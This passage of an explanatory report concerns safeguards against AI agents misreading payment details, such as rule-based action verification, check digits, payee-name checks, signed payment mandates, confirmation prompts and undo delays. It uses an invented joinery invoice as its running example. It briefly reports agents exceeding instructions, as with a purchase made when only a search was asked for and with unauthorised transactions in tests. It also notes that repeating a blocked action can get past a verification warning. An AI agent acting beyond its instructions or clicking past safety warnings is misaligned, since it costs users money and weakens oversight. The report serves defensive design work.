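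These checks tend to catch either nearly all misreadings of a value or none. Comparing the form with a typed instruction would catch every misreading of a value that appears in the instruction, but no misreadings of other values. So the firm has to find an outside fact to check each important value against.

### VeriSafe Agent: turning the instruction into a rule

Lee, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification*, introduced VeriSafe Agent, which compares a phone agent's actions with the user's instruction before the app carries them out. (These are not the Lee and colleagues who built FaithC4.) Lee, Im and colleagues wanted to check actions in advance because nobody can take back a payment or message, and to avoid having a language model judge every step because its errors add up over a long task.

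The system works in four steps:

1. **The app's developer describes its states.** A state is a named set of variables, such as the payee, amount and date on a payment form. The developer also adds triggers to important buttons. A trigger is a few lines of code that report what pressing the button would do.
2. **A language model turns the instruction into rules.** The researchers used GPT-4o. A program checks the grammar of the rules, then one model translates them back into plain English and another compares the result with the instruction.
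3. **The trigger intercepts the agent's action.** It reports the state that the action would produce, using values from the app itself instead of a screenshot.
4. **An ordinary program compares that state with the rules.** If the action passes, the app carries it out. If not, the agent receives a list of the conditions it hasn't met.

Each rule consists of conditions joined by "and" (∧) and an arrow to the step they permit. For the Marlow payment, the rules could be:

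PaymentForm(payee = "Marlow Joinery Ltd", amount = 1480.00, currency = GBP, date ≤ 6 February 2027) → Pay

Pay ∧ PaymentResult(success = True) → Done

Suppose the agent misreads the invoice and types 1430.00. When it presses Pay, the trigger reports that amount, the condition "amount = 1480.00" is false, and the app doesn't send the payment. A payment date of 2 June would also fail. A missing value would fail too, because any condition on a variable the app hasn't reported counts as false.

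A condition can fail even when the agent is acting correctly. For example, if an agent orders 8 doors by pressing a plus button, the quantity has to pass through 7. VeriSafe Agent therefore only warns the agent about most failures, and lets the action through if the agent repeats it. It keeps blocking the action only if the agent has marked it as critical. This is a weakness for payments, since an agent that forgets to mark Pay as critical could get past the warning by clicking again. Having the developer mark the button in the code would be safer.

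#### Results

The researchers tested the system on 300 instructions for 18 phone apps. Half came with a sequence of actions that carried them out correctly. In the other half, the researchers changed a detail so that the actions no longer matched the instruction.

The system's accuracy ranged from 94.3% to 98.3%. At its best, it wrongly flagged four of 150 correct sequences (2.7%) and missed one of 150 wrong ones (0.7%). With a sample this small, the true miss rate could still be about 3%. The better of the system's two versions had a ready-made list of suitable conditions for each instruction, which the researchers assumed would be available.

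VeriSafe Agent's feedback also helped the agent finish tasks. The agent completed 10 of 25 harder tasks by itself. With the feedback, it completed 9 of the 15 it had failed, or 13 with the ready-made conditions. Feedback from a GPT-4o reviewer didn't help it complete any of the 15. When that reviewer judged actions in advance, it also raised false alarms on 60% of the correct sequences for these tasks.

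The system uses a language model only to write the rules, so the added cost hardly grows with task length. A reviewer that checks every action roughly doubles the agent's cost.

The results don't show how well the system would distinguish nearly identical values. One altered instruction, for example, changed "top-selling books" to "newly released books", a much larger change than one digit. Amounts should be easy, because the program can compare numbers exactly. Names are more of a concern, because VeriSafe Agent treats two texts as equal if their similarity in meaning, as measured by a language model, is at least 0.7. This lets "Jan 01" match "January 1st", but "Marlow Joinery Ltd" and "Marlow Joiners Ltd" could well match too. A payment rule should require an exact match for the name and the account number.

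The rule also needs a trustworthy source for any value missing from the instruction. For the amount, that source has to be the user or the firm's accounting records. If the agent fills in the amount from its own misreading, the rule will require £1,430.00 and block the right payment.

#### Code inside every app

The main drawback of this method is that each app needs extra code. Lee, Im and colleagues estimate about 10 lines per app, though they also say that each state typically takes 5 to 10 lines, so a complicated app would need more. The amount of code is probably a smaller obstacle than access to the app, since only a bank can add a trigger to its own app.

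The researchers also didn't have the source code of the commercial apps in their test, so they labelled the screens by hand with the information that the triggers would have reported. The test therefore measures the rules and the comparison, but not how well developers would write the triggers.

A firm whose agent works in a browser can build a limited version without the bank's help, by having its own application block the click on Pay until the form's text matches the rule.

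Several later systems instead check the outcome after the action. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) trains an agent to predict the effect of each action and compare that prediction with what appears on the screen, so the check still depends on reading pixels. *StructAgent* (2026) inspects the resulting file, app or browser state. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) can read files and app databases as well as screenshots, so it can find effects that the screen doesn't show.

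All of this comes too late for a payment that has already gone out, but the last two methods could help if the agent first saves the payment as a draft in the accounting software. A program could then compare the stored draft with the invoice record before releasing the money.

### Checking the arithmetic

The Marlow invoice lists 8 doors at £185.00, and 8 × £185.00 = £1,480.00. If the model reads the total as £1,430.00, a program finds a £50 difference and halts the payment. It would also halt if the model misread the quantity as 3 or the price as £135.00. If the model misreads only one of the three values, the multiplication will always be wrong, even if the model makes the same mistake every time.

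An invoice with tax allows more checks. Suppose Marlow Joinery sends another bill for 4 doors at £185.00 plus 20% VAT. The subtotal is £740.00, the tax £148.00 and the total £888.00. Three equations should hold:

- A: quantity × unit price = subtotal
- B: subtotal × 20% = tax
- C: subtotal + tax = total

The equations that fail suggest which value the model misread:

| Misread value | A | B | C |
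|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity or unit price | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Subtotal | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Tax | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Total | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The agent should use this pattern only to decide what to read again. If the joiner took £50 off the total without listing the discount, equation C would fail just as it does when the model misreads the total. An agent that "corrected" the total would then overpay.

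Some tolerance is necessary because a supplier may round the tax on each line separately. A penny per line is usually enough. A tolerance of 1% would be far too loose, since it would let £1,490.00 pass as £1,480.00.

Checking the arithmetic can catch a misreading only if the model hasn't already made the numbers agree, as some models did with receipts in Wang and colleagues' tests. To prevent this, the application can crop each figure, ask the model about it in a separate request, and have a program do the calculation.

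Correct arithmetic doesn't show that the agent has the right invoice, since Marlow Joiners' bill for £1,430.00 presumably adds up too. Some bills also show only one figure, so there is no arithmetic to check.

The firm's own records can help in both cases. Accountants often compare an invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note before they approve it. If the firm's software holds the order for 8 doors at £185.00 as text, a program can calculate the expected amount without reading an image. This fails if the agent created the order record by reading the same invoice, because the record would then contain the same mistake.

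### Check digits in account numbers

Some numbers contain check digits, which a program can use to test whether the rest of the number is plausible. An International Bank Account Number (IBAN) has two. A British IBAN has 22 characters: the country code GB, the two check digits, four letters for the bank, a six-digit sort code that identifies the branch, and an eight-digit account number.

Suppose Marlow Joinery's invented IBAN is GB78 TEST 1234 5631 4866 20. The program tests it in three steps:

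1. Move the first four characters to the end: TEST12345631486620GB78.
2. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. This gives 2914282912345631486620161178.
3. Divide by 97. The remainder must be 1, and here it is.

If the model reads the 8 in the account number as a 3, the IBAN becomes GB78 TEST 1234 5631 4366 20. The remainder is now 47, so the program rejects the IBAN.

The IBAN test catches every single misread digit. Changing one digit changes the whole number by 1 to 9 times a power of ten, and 97 never divides that amount exactly. The test also catches any swap of two different neighbouring digits, and a missing digit makes the IBAN too short. If the model gets several characters wrong, about one in 97 of the resulting numbers will pass by chance.

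The program should reject a faulty number rather than repair it. In the misread IBAN above, two different single-digit changes to the sort code or account number would bring the remainder back to 1. One changes the 3 back to an 8, and the other changes the first digit of the sort code from 1 to 4, giving GB78 TEST 4234 5631 4366 20, which passes the test with two wrong digits.

A valid IBAN can also belong to someone else. Marlow Joiners' invented IBAN, GB38 TEST 1234 5652 0719 04, leaves a remainder of 1 as well. Check digits show only that a number is well formed, so the agent can't use them to confirm who owns the account or whether it exists.

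British bank forms usually ask for a sort code and account number instead of an IBAN. Many of these numbers satisfy a simpler test, whose formula depends on the sort code. If the invoice also gives the IBAN, a program can check more reliably by confirming that the IBAN passes its own test and contains the same sort code and account number as the form.

The Bitcoin addresses that caused trouble for Operator have a much stronger safeguard. A traditional 34-character address includes a checksum that catches all but about one in 4 billion random errors. Names, email addresses and most invoice numbers have no such check.

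### Bank checks of the payee's name

A bank can check whether an account belongs to the named payee, which check digits can't show. British banks do this through a service called Confirmation of Payee. When a customer pays a new account, the customer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name given matches the one on the account.

Suppose the agent enters "Marlow Joinery Ltd" with Marlow Joiners' account number. The names differ, so the bank should report a problem. Because they are similar, it may call them a close match and show the name on the account.

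The service doesn't necessarily stop the payment. According to Electronic Payments International, the bank warns the customer about the mismatch and the associated risk. An agent could dismiss that warning as a routine pop-up, so the firm's application should stop the payment unless the bank reports a full match.

According to Pay.UK's *Confirmation of Payee: The journey so far* (2025), more than 320 organisations use the service, including over 99% of those that send Faster Payments, the country's near-instant bank transfers. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* reports more than 2 million checks a day.

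Pay.UK, which runs the service, also reports a 53% reduction in the rate of claims to recover payments sent in error. It doesn't say which periods it compared, and other changes may have contributed to the reduction. The service was also built for people, so an agent would get the same benefit only if it responded to the alerts at least as well as people do.

The EU has introduced a similar service called Verification of Payee. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the IBAN before the customer authorises a transfer.

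Neither service can catch the error when the agent picks the wrong entry and the name and account both belong to Marlow Joiners. They also don't check the amount or due date. In Britain, the check is designed for first-time payments, so it may not run again when the agent selects a saved payee.

### Limits set in advance

A user who can't give the exact value may still be able to set limits on it. These are some limits the firm could use:

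| Limit | An error it stops | An error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| No payment above £2,000 | £14,800.00 for £1,480.00 | £1,430.00 for £1,480.00 |
| Only payees on an approved list | A stranger's account | Marlow Joiners, if the firm pays both companies |
| Payment within 45 days of the invoice date | 2 June for 6 February | 8 February for 6 February |
| Amount between £1,475 and £1,485 | £1,430.00 for £1,480.00 | £1,481.00 for £1,480.00 |

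The last limit is the most useful here, but to set it the firm must know roughly what the doors should cost. The general ceiling is easier to set because it covers every supplier. It limits the loss from one bad payment but does little to confirm that the amount is right.

Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026) reports that users can set a hard spending cap before Gemini makes purchases. A cap can't catch an amount that is too low or a payment to the wrong company, so a firm would still need a minimum amount and a list of approved recipients.

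The bank or the firm's application should enforce payment limits. If the limits exist only in the agent's instructions, the agent may overlook them, or misread an amount and conclude that the payment is within the limit.

### Sending the amount as signed data

All these checks look for errors after the model has read a value. With a payment protocol, the seller's software can send the amount and payee as data, so the model doesn't have to read them from the screen.

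Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, does this for purchases. When the user is present, a payment works roughly as follows:

1. The agent chooses the goods, and the merchant's software creates a cart and signs it digitally. The signature is a code calculated from the contents with a secret key, so changing even one digit makes it invalid.
2. The user sees the cart on a "trusted surface", a part of the software designed to obtain informed consent.
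3. The user approves it by signing a "Checkout Mandate", which lists the goods and confirms the purchase.
4. The merchant receives that mandate. A separate "Payment Mandate" goes to the companies that process the payment.

In the first version of AP2, the equivalent of the Checkout Mandate contains the payee's identity, the exact goods, the delivery address, the amount and the currency. If Marlow Joinery sold doors this way, its software would send 1480.00 GBP as text, so the agent would not need to read the total from a picture. If the agent changed the amount to 1430.00, the signature would no longer match.

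The user can also authorise a purchase in advance. The agent first repeats back what it thinks the user wants. The user then signs a mandate with conditions such as "8 doors from Marlow Joinery for no more than £1,500". The mandate stays "open" until the agent finds a purchase that meets the conditions. It resembles a VeriSafe rule, except that the user has signed it.

A signature doesn't prove the order is what the user wanted. If the agent misreads a shopping list and asks for 9 doors, the merchant will sign a valid cart for 9. The user has to notice the error before approving the cart, unless a signed condition already rules it out.

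Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent buys a shirt after the user told it only to find one. The retailer, the agent's provider and the payment service may each have accurate records, but none of those records links the charge to the user's instruction. The article proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that other companies' systems can enforce, and that the user approve those limits before the agent starts.

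#### Use in late 2026

AP2 reached consumers only recently. In July, Lumar's *AP2*, a guide from a company that tests websites, still listed adoption as "early pilots". On 17 November, Google announced that purchases through Gemini would use the protocol, with digital tokens replacing card numbers. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these payments are part of a set of features starting in the US. Two days later, *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles* (Rao and AssembleDebug, 2026) described a new page listing purchases made through Gemini.

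The shared standards are less advanced. In April, Google contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes specifications in development that will draw on AP2 and a related system from Mastercard. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, was also developing a way to share what a customer had authorised an agent to do.

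The protocol is also a poor fit for the Marlow payment so far. The first version of AP2 supported payment methods such as cards and left full support for bank transfers to later versions. According to Nawrocki (2026), in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*, the main addition in April's version was support for purchases made while the user is absent. A firm that pays its joiner by bank transfer can get part of the benefit more simply by asking for invoices as structured data that its accounting software can import. The amount, due date and account number then arrive as characters that a program can compare with the bank's form.

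## Asking the user to confirm, and leaving time to undo

Sometimes an agent has no other source to check a value against. For example, a user may say "pay the Marlow invoice" without naming an amount, when the invoice is a scan and the firm has no purchase order for it. The last safeguard is then for the agent to ask the user to approve the payment before sending it.

### What confirmations did for Operator

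In January 2025, OpenAI published a count of the mistakes Operator made before the company added any safeguards. It gave the model 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes, but the other five were partly irreversible or possibly severe:

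- It sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- It wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk, on two occasions.
- It set a medication reminder for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

With only 100 tasks, the true rate of these more serious errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. OpenAI doesn't state how many of the 13 errors were misreadings. (Operator's trouble with random strings such as Bitcoin addresses came from separate tests.)

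OpenAI's main remedy was to have the model ask the user before finalising an action with outside effects, such as sending an email. On 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, the model asked in 92% of cases that needed confirmation. OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%.

It doesn't explain how it calculated the 90%, and it describes no test of whether users noticed the mistakes when asked. The benefit depends on both:

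reduction in errors = share of risky steps where the agent asks × share of errors the user then catches

Asking for confirmation 92% of the time would remove 92% of errors if users caught every error, but only 46% if they caught half. OpenAI's figure therefore seems to depend on users being very attentive.

Operator also refused some tasks outright, including banking transactions, which it declined in 94% of test cases. It would probably have turned down the Marlow payment.

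### Newer models ask more reliably

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) report later figures. The tests may differ between releases, so small changes in the figures mean little.

| Model | General score for asking | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | Not given | Not given |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
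| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

(OpenAI considers the 91.0% too low, because many of the apparent failures were faults in the test.)

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports what the agents did as well as whether they asked for confirmation. The tests used realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and similar resources that made mistakes likely. With a written policy on when to ask, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Some of these failures may have been wrong-entry errors, but OpenAI doesn't report those separately.

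Agents can also ask too often. In its report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI tracks "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" as a fault.

An agent that asks before every payment can still get the facts in its question wrong. If it misreads the Marlow total and asks "Pay £1,430.00?", a test of confirmation rates would count that as a success because the agent asked at the right moment.

### A question that can expose the misreading

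If an agent misreads the screen and repeats that reading when it asks for confirmation, it is asking the user to approve the error. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe a small case of this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, a browser agent. One participant was ordering a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries. The agent reported in its log that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

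The Marlow agent could word its question in several ways:

| What the user sees | If the agent misread the total as £1,430.00 | If the agent selected Marlow Joiners at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| "Pay the Marlow invoice?" | Nothing looks wrong | Nothing looks wrong |
| Amount, full payee name, account ending and date | The user has to remember the right amount | The user has to notice "Joiners" |
| The same details beside a crop of the invoice | The crop shows £1,480.00 | The crop shows "Marlow Joinery Ltd" and a different account number |

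The confirmation request should spell out the month, so that a user who sees "2 June 2027" beside the invoice's 06/02/2027 has a chance of noticing that the day and month were swapped.

The crop has to come from the invoice, at full resolution, and include the supplier's name and the "Total due" label. The details next to it should come from the text in the form, because the agent's notes might give the right amount when the form doesn't.

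Even this prompt fails if the agent opened the wrong invoice, because the crop and the form would match. Quoting the user's original request ("pay Marlow Joinery for the 8 doors") above them lets the user check both against it.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend much the same for agents in general. They say a confirmation request should quote the user's instruction exactly, take the details from a trusted record instead of the agent's description, state the combined effect of the action and let the reviewer open the evidence. They also recommend another check if the details change after the review. For example, an approval of £1,480.00 should not cover a form that now contains £1,840.00.

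### Whether people notice

Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor, but the file contains raw invoice rows and the user had allowed only totals.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median decision time |
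|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

When prompts gave more information, people approved fewer bad requests, but they decided more slowly and refused a few more good ones. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the bad requests. Half of the requests in the study were bad, and users would have less reason to stay alert with an agent that is usually right.

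These scenarios involved malicious instructions hidden in what the agent read, and spotting them takes reasoning about earlier steps. Spotting a misread digit is simpler, but people are not good at that either.

The closest evidence comes from online banking. Some banks text customers the account number the bank received, along with a code for approving the transfer. *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) reports an experiment in which the number in the message differed from the one the customer intended. According to Electronic Payments International, the participants played customers of a simulated bank. The transfer still went through 21% of the time when about half or more of the digits were wrong, and 61% of the time when only one of eight was wrong.

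The participants caught about 39% of single-digit errors. If an agent asked for confirmation 92% of the time and its users were equally attentive, it would avoid only about 36% of such errors (0.92 × 0.39), far below 90%.

Users may be better at checking an amount such as £1,430.00 than an account number, because the amount is shorter and means something to the person who owes it. No one seems to have published a test of whether users notice misread amounts in an agent's confirmation prompts.

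The experiment also shows a limit of showing only the "account ending". If one digit of an eight-digit number is wrong, there is an even chance that the prompt leaves it out. The last four digits help the user tell one payee from another, but software should compare the whole number, as Alzomai and colleagues also proposed.

### Attention and repetition

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and traced 105 of them partly to problems with the user's review. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. The sample contains only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often users stop reading prompts.

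*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this "approval fatigue". Users may not notice it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) interviewed and observed 12 people and found that they often lapsed in overseeing agents without realising it. Telling users to pay attention is therefore unlikely to help much.

A clearer display may not be enough either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built one that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

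Having the user watch the agent work is not enough either. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent avoided manipulative web designs more often in 14 of 16 tasks, largely by stopping the agent when it did something unexpected. But they focused on the agent's path and overlooked the rest of the page, and eight of them described switching between the agent's written plan and the live screen, often missing actions. A user could also miss a misread amount, because typing 1430.00 into the right box doesn't look unexpected.

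Programs should first run the checks that need no human, and the agent should ask the user to confirm only those steps that are hard to undo.

### Lessons from hospital ordering systems

Hospitals have studied a similar problem for years. A doctor with several records open can order a drug for the wrong patient, and the order form looks normal.

*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians and 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to confirm them. Another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen opened. A third group had neither step.

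To count errors, the researchers looked for orders that a clinician cancelled and soon placed again for a different patient. Of the 223 such events they checked, 170 were wrong-patient orders. The single click reduced the odds of such an event by 16%, and typing the details reduced them by 40%.

Other hospitals found effects of similar size, though without randomisation:

| Study | What staff had to do | Fall in wrong-patient orders |
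|---|---|---|
| Adelman and colleagues | Click once | 16% (odds) |
| Adelman and colleagues | Type initials, gender and age | 40% (odds) |
| Green and colleagues | Confirm the patient after a forced 2.5-second wait | 30% at first, 24.8% after two years |
| *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* | Re-enter the patient's identity | 35% over eight weeks |

*Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) reports the two-year effect of a prompt that staff saw at the start of every ordering session. The effect faded but did not disappear. Preventing each error took 1.5 hours of doctors' time, or about 1,300 prompts at an average of 4.2 seconds each. NEJM Clinician puts the error rate at 2.0 per 1,000 orders before the change and 1.4 after it, so nearly all of those prompts interrupted someone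 who had the right patient.

Typing takes a little longer. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) measured 6.2 extra seconds per session, or 4.0 for staff who were used to it.

A payment prompt can use the same idea. It shows the crop of the Marlow invoice with an empty box, and the user types the total. A program compares the user's 1480.00 with the form's 1430.00 and stops the payment because they differ. The prompt must not display the agent's figure first, or the user may copy it. If each check takes about six seconds, a firm that pays 100 bills a month would spend about ten minutes a month on them.

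The comparison with hospitals is limited because the clinicians knew which patient they meant, while a user who has never seen the invoice can only copy what the crop shows. Copying it would expose a misread total but not a wrong invoice. Even the best of these prompts prevented fewer than half of the errors.

Two measures take less effort and don't interrupt anyone. In a study of about 2.6 million orders, *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* linked a photo in the patient's record to fewer wrong-patient orders, with no extra time for staff. The crop of the invoice serves a similar purpose, although reading a number takes longer than recognising a face.

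The other measure is to make names less alike. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes a newborn unit that replaced names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson" with "Wendysgirl Jackson" and "Brendagirl Johnson". The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%. If its bank allows nicknames for saved payees, the firm could call one "Doors, Leeds (Marlow Joinery)" and the other "Hull (Marlow Joiners)" to help both the agent and the user.

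### Where the pause goes in a batch

When Claude sends a batch of actions, it matters when the application asks the user to confirm. For the Marlow payment, the batch could contain a click on the payee, the typed amount, a click on Pay and a request for a screenshot. If the application asks when this batch arrives, the form is still empty, but if it asks after running the batch, the money has already been sent.

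Checking before each action, as Anthropic advises, avoids both problems without asking the user four questions. The application runs the actions in order, and before each one a program checks whether it needs approval. Here the program lets the first two through and stops at the click on Pay. It then captures the completed form, asks the user to approve the click, and waits for an answer.

The program has to recognise every way of submitting the form. Pressing Return in the amount box may do the same as clicking Pay.

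If the user says no, the application can treat the click as a failed action. Under Anthropic's rules for failures, it returns an error with the reason, skips the remaining actions in the batch and reports them as not executed. Claude can then work out what to do next. If the user says yes an hour later, the application should read the form again before it clicks, in case the page has changed or expired.

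Developers can also limit Claude to one action per response. This makes the pause for confirmation simpler to build but slows the agent, and the application still has to stop the agent before it clicks Pay.

### Leaving time to undo

A delay turns an irreversible step into a reversible one for a while. Many everyday programs already offer one:

| Step | How to leave time | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Hold it in the outbox, or leave it as a draft | Gmail's "undo send" lasts at most 30 seconds |
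| Paying a supplier | Schedule the payment for just before the due date | An urgent bill leaves no time |
| Placing an order | Buy from a shop that allows free cancellation | The window may close when the shop starts work or dispatches the goods |
| Deleting a record | Move it to the bin or an archive | Some programs empty the bin automatically |

A delay helps only if a person or a program checks the action again before the delay ends. Thirty seconds suits a person who notices a slip just after clicking Send. It helps less with an agent's errors, since half of those that Hu and colleagues traced took at least 17 steps to surface. The hospital figures suggest that a few minutes can be worthwhile. Columbia University reports that clinicians cancelled more than 5,000 wrong-patient orders within 10 minutes in a single year, although the measure leaves out errors that took longer to notice. An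 application could hold an agent's emails for 10 minutes while a different model compares each address with the firm's contact list.

Payments with a due date allow much more time to undo a mistake. Suppose the agent handles the Marlow invoice on 11 January. The invoice is due on Saturday 6 February 2027, so the agent schedules the payment for Friday 5 February. British banks generally let customers cancel a scheduled payment until the end of the working day before, which gives the firm more than three weeks. Someone can check the scheduled payments against their invoices once a week, which is easier to do properly than answering a question in the middle of other work. According to *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, nurses often skipped checking a drug against the order when someone interrupted them.

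For a new payee, the agent can first send a test payment of £1.00. Someone then asks Marlow Joinery, on a phone number the firm already had, whether it has arrived. If it has, the agent sends the remaining £1,479.00 to the same saved payee without retyping the account number. This catches a misread account number at a cost of £1. It doesn't check the amount of the second payment, and it fails if the agent has picked Marlow Joiners and asks that company to confirm. The test adds less where the bank checks payee names, but it still shows that the money reaches the supplier.

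### Who bears the loss

If nobody catches the error in time, the user often has to pay for it. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026), Aaron Painter of the identity company Nametag explains that banks treat an authorised agent's purchases as the customer's responsibility, even if the agent bought the wrong thing. According to the article, American Express is the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI.

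KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports a similar warning from Bank of America, Capital One, ING and other banks. US rules let consumers dispute unauthorised charges and certain billing errors, but a customer who let an agent buy things may not be able to dispute its purchases as unauthorised.

Both articles concern American shoppers, but the Marlow payment is a British bank transfer. Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank that uses the account number it received isn't liable if that number is wrong, though it must make reasonable efforts to recover the money. If the agent misread a digit, the firm would depend on those efforts and on the goodwill of whoever received the £1,480.00.

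Kiplinger advises giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance and switching on instant alerts. After a mistake, it recommends quickly disputing the charge in writing, revoking the agent's access and keeping screenshots. The firm should also save each confirmation prompt exactly as the user saw it. Without that record, the firm can't show whether its employee approved £1,430.00 or was only asked about "the Marlow invoice".
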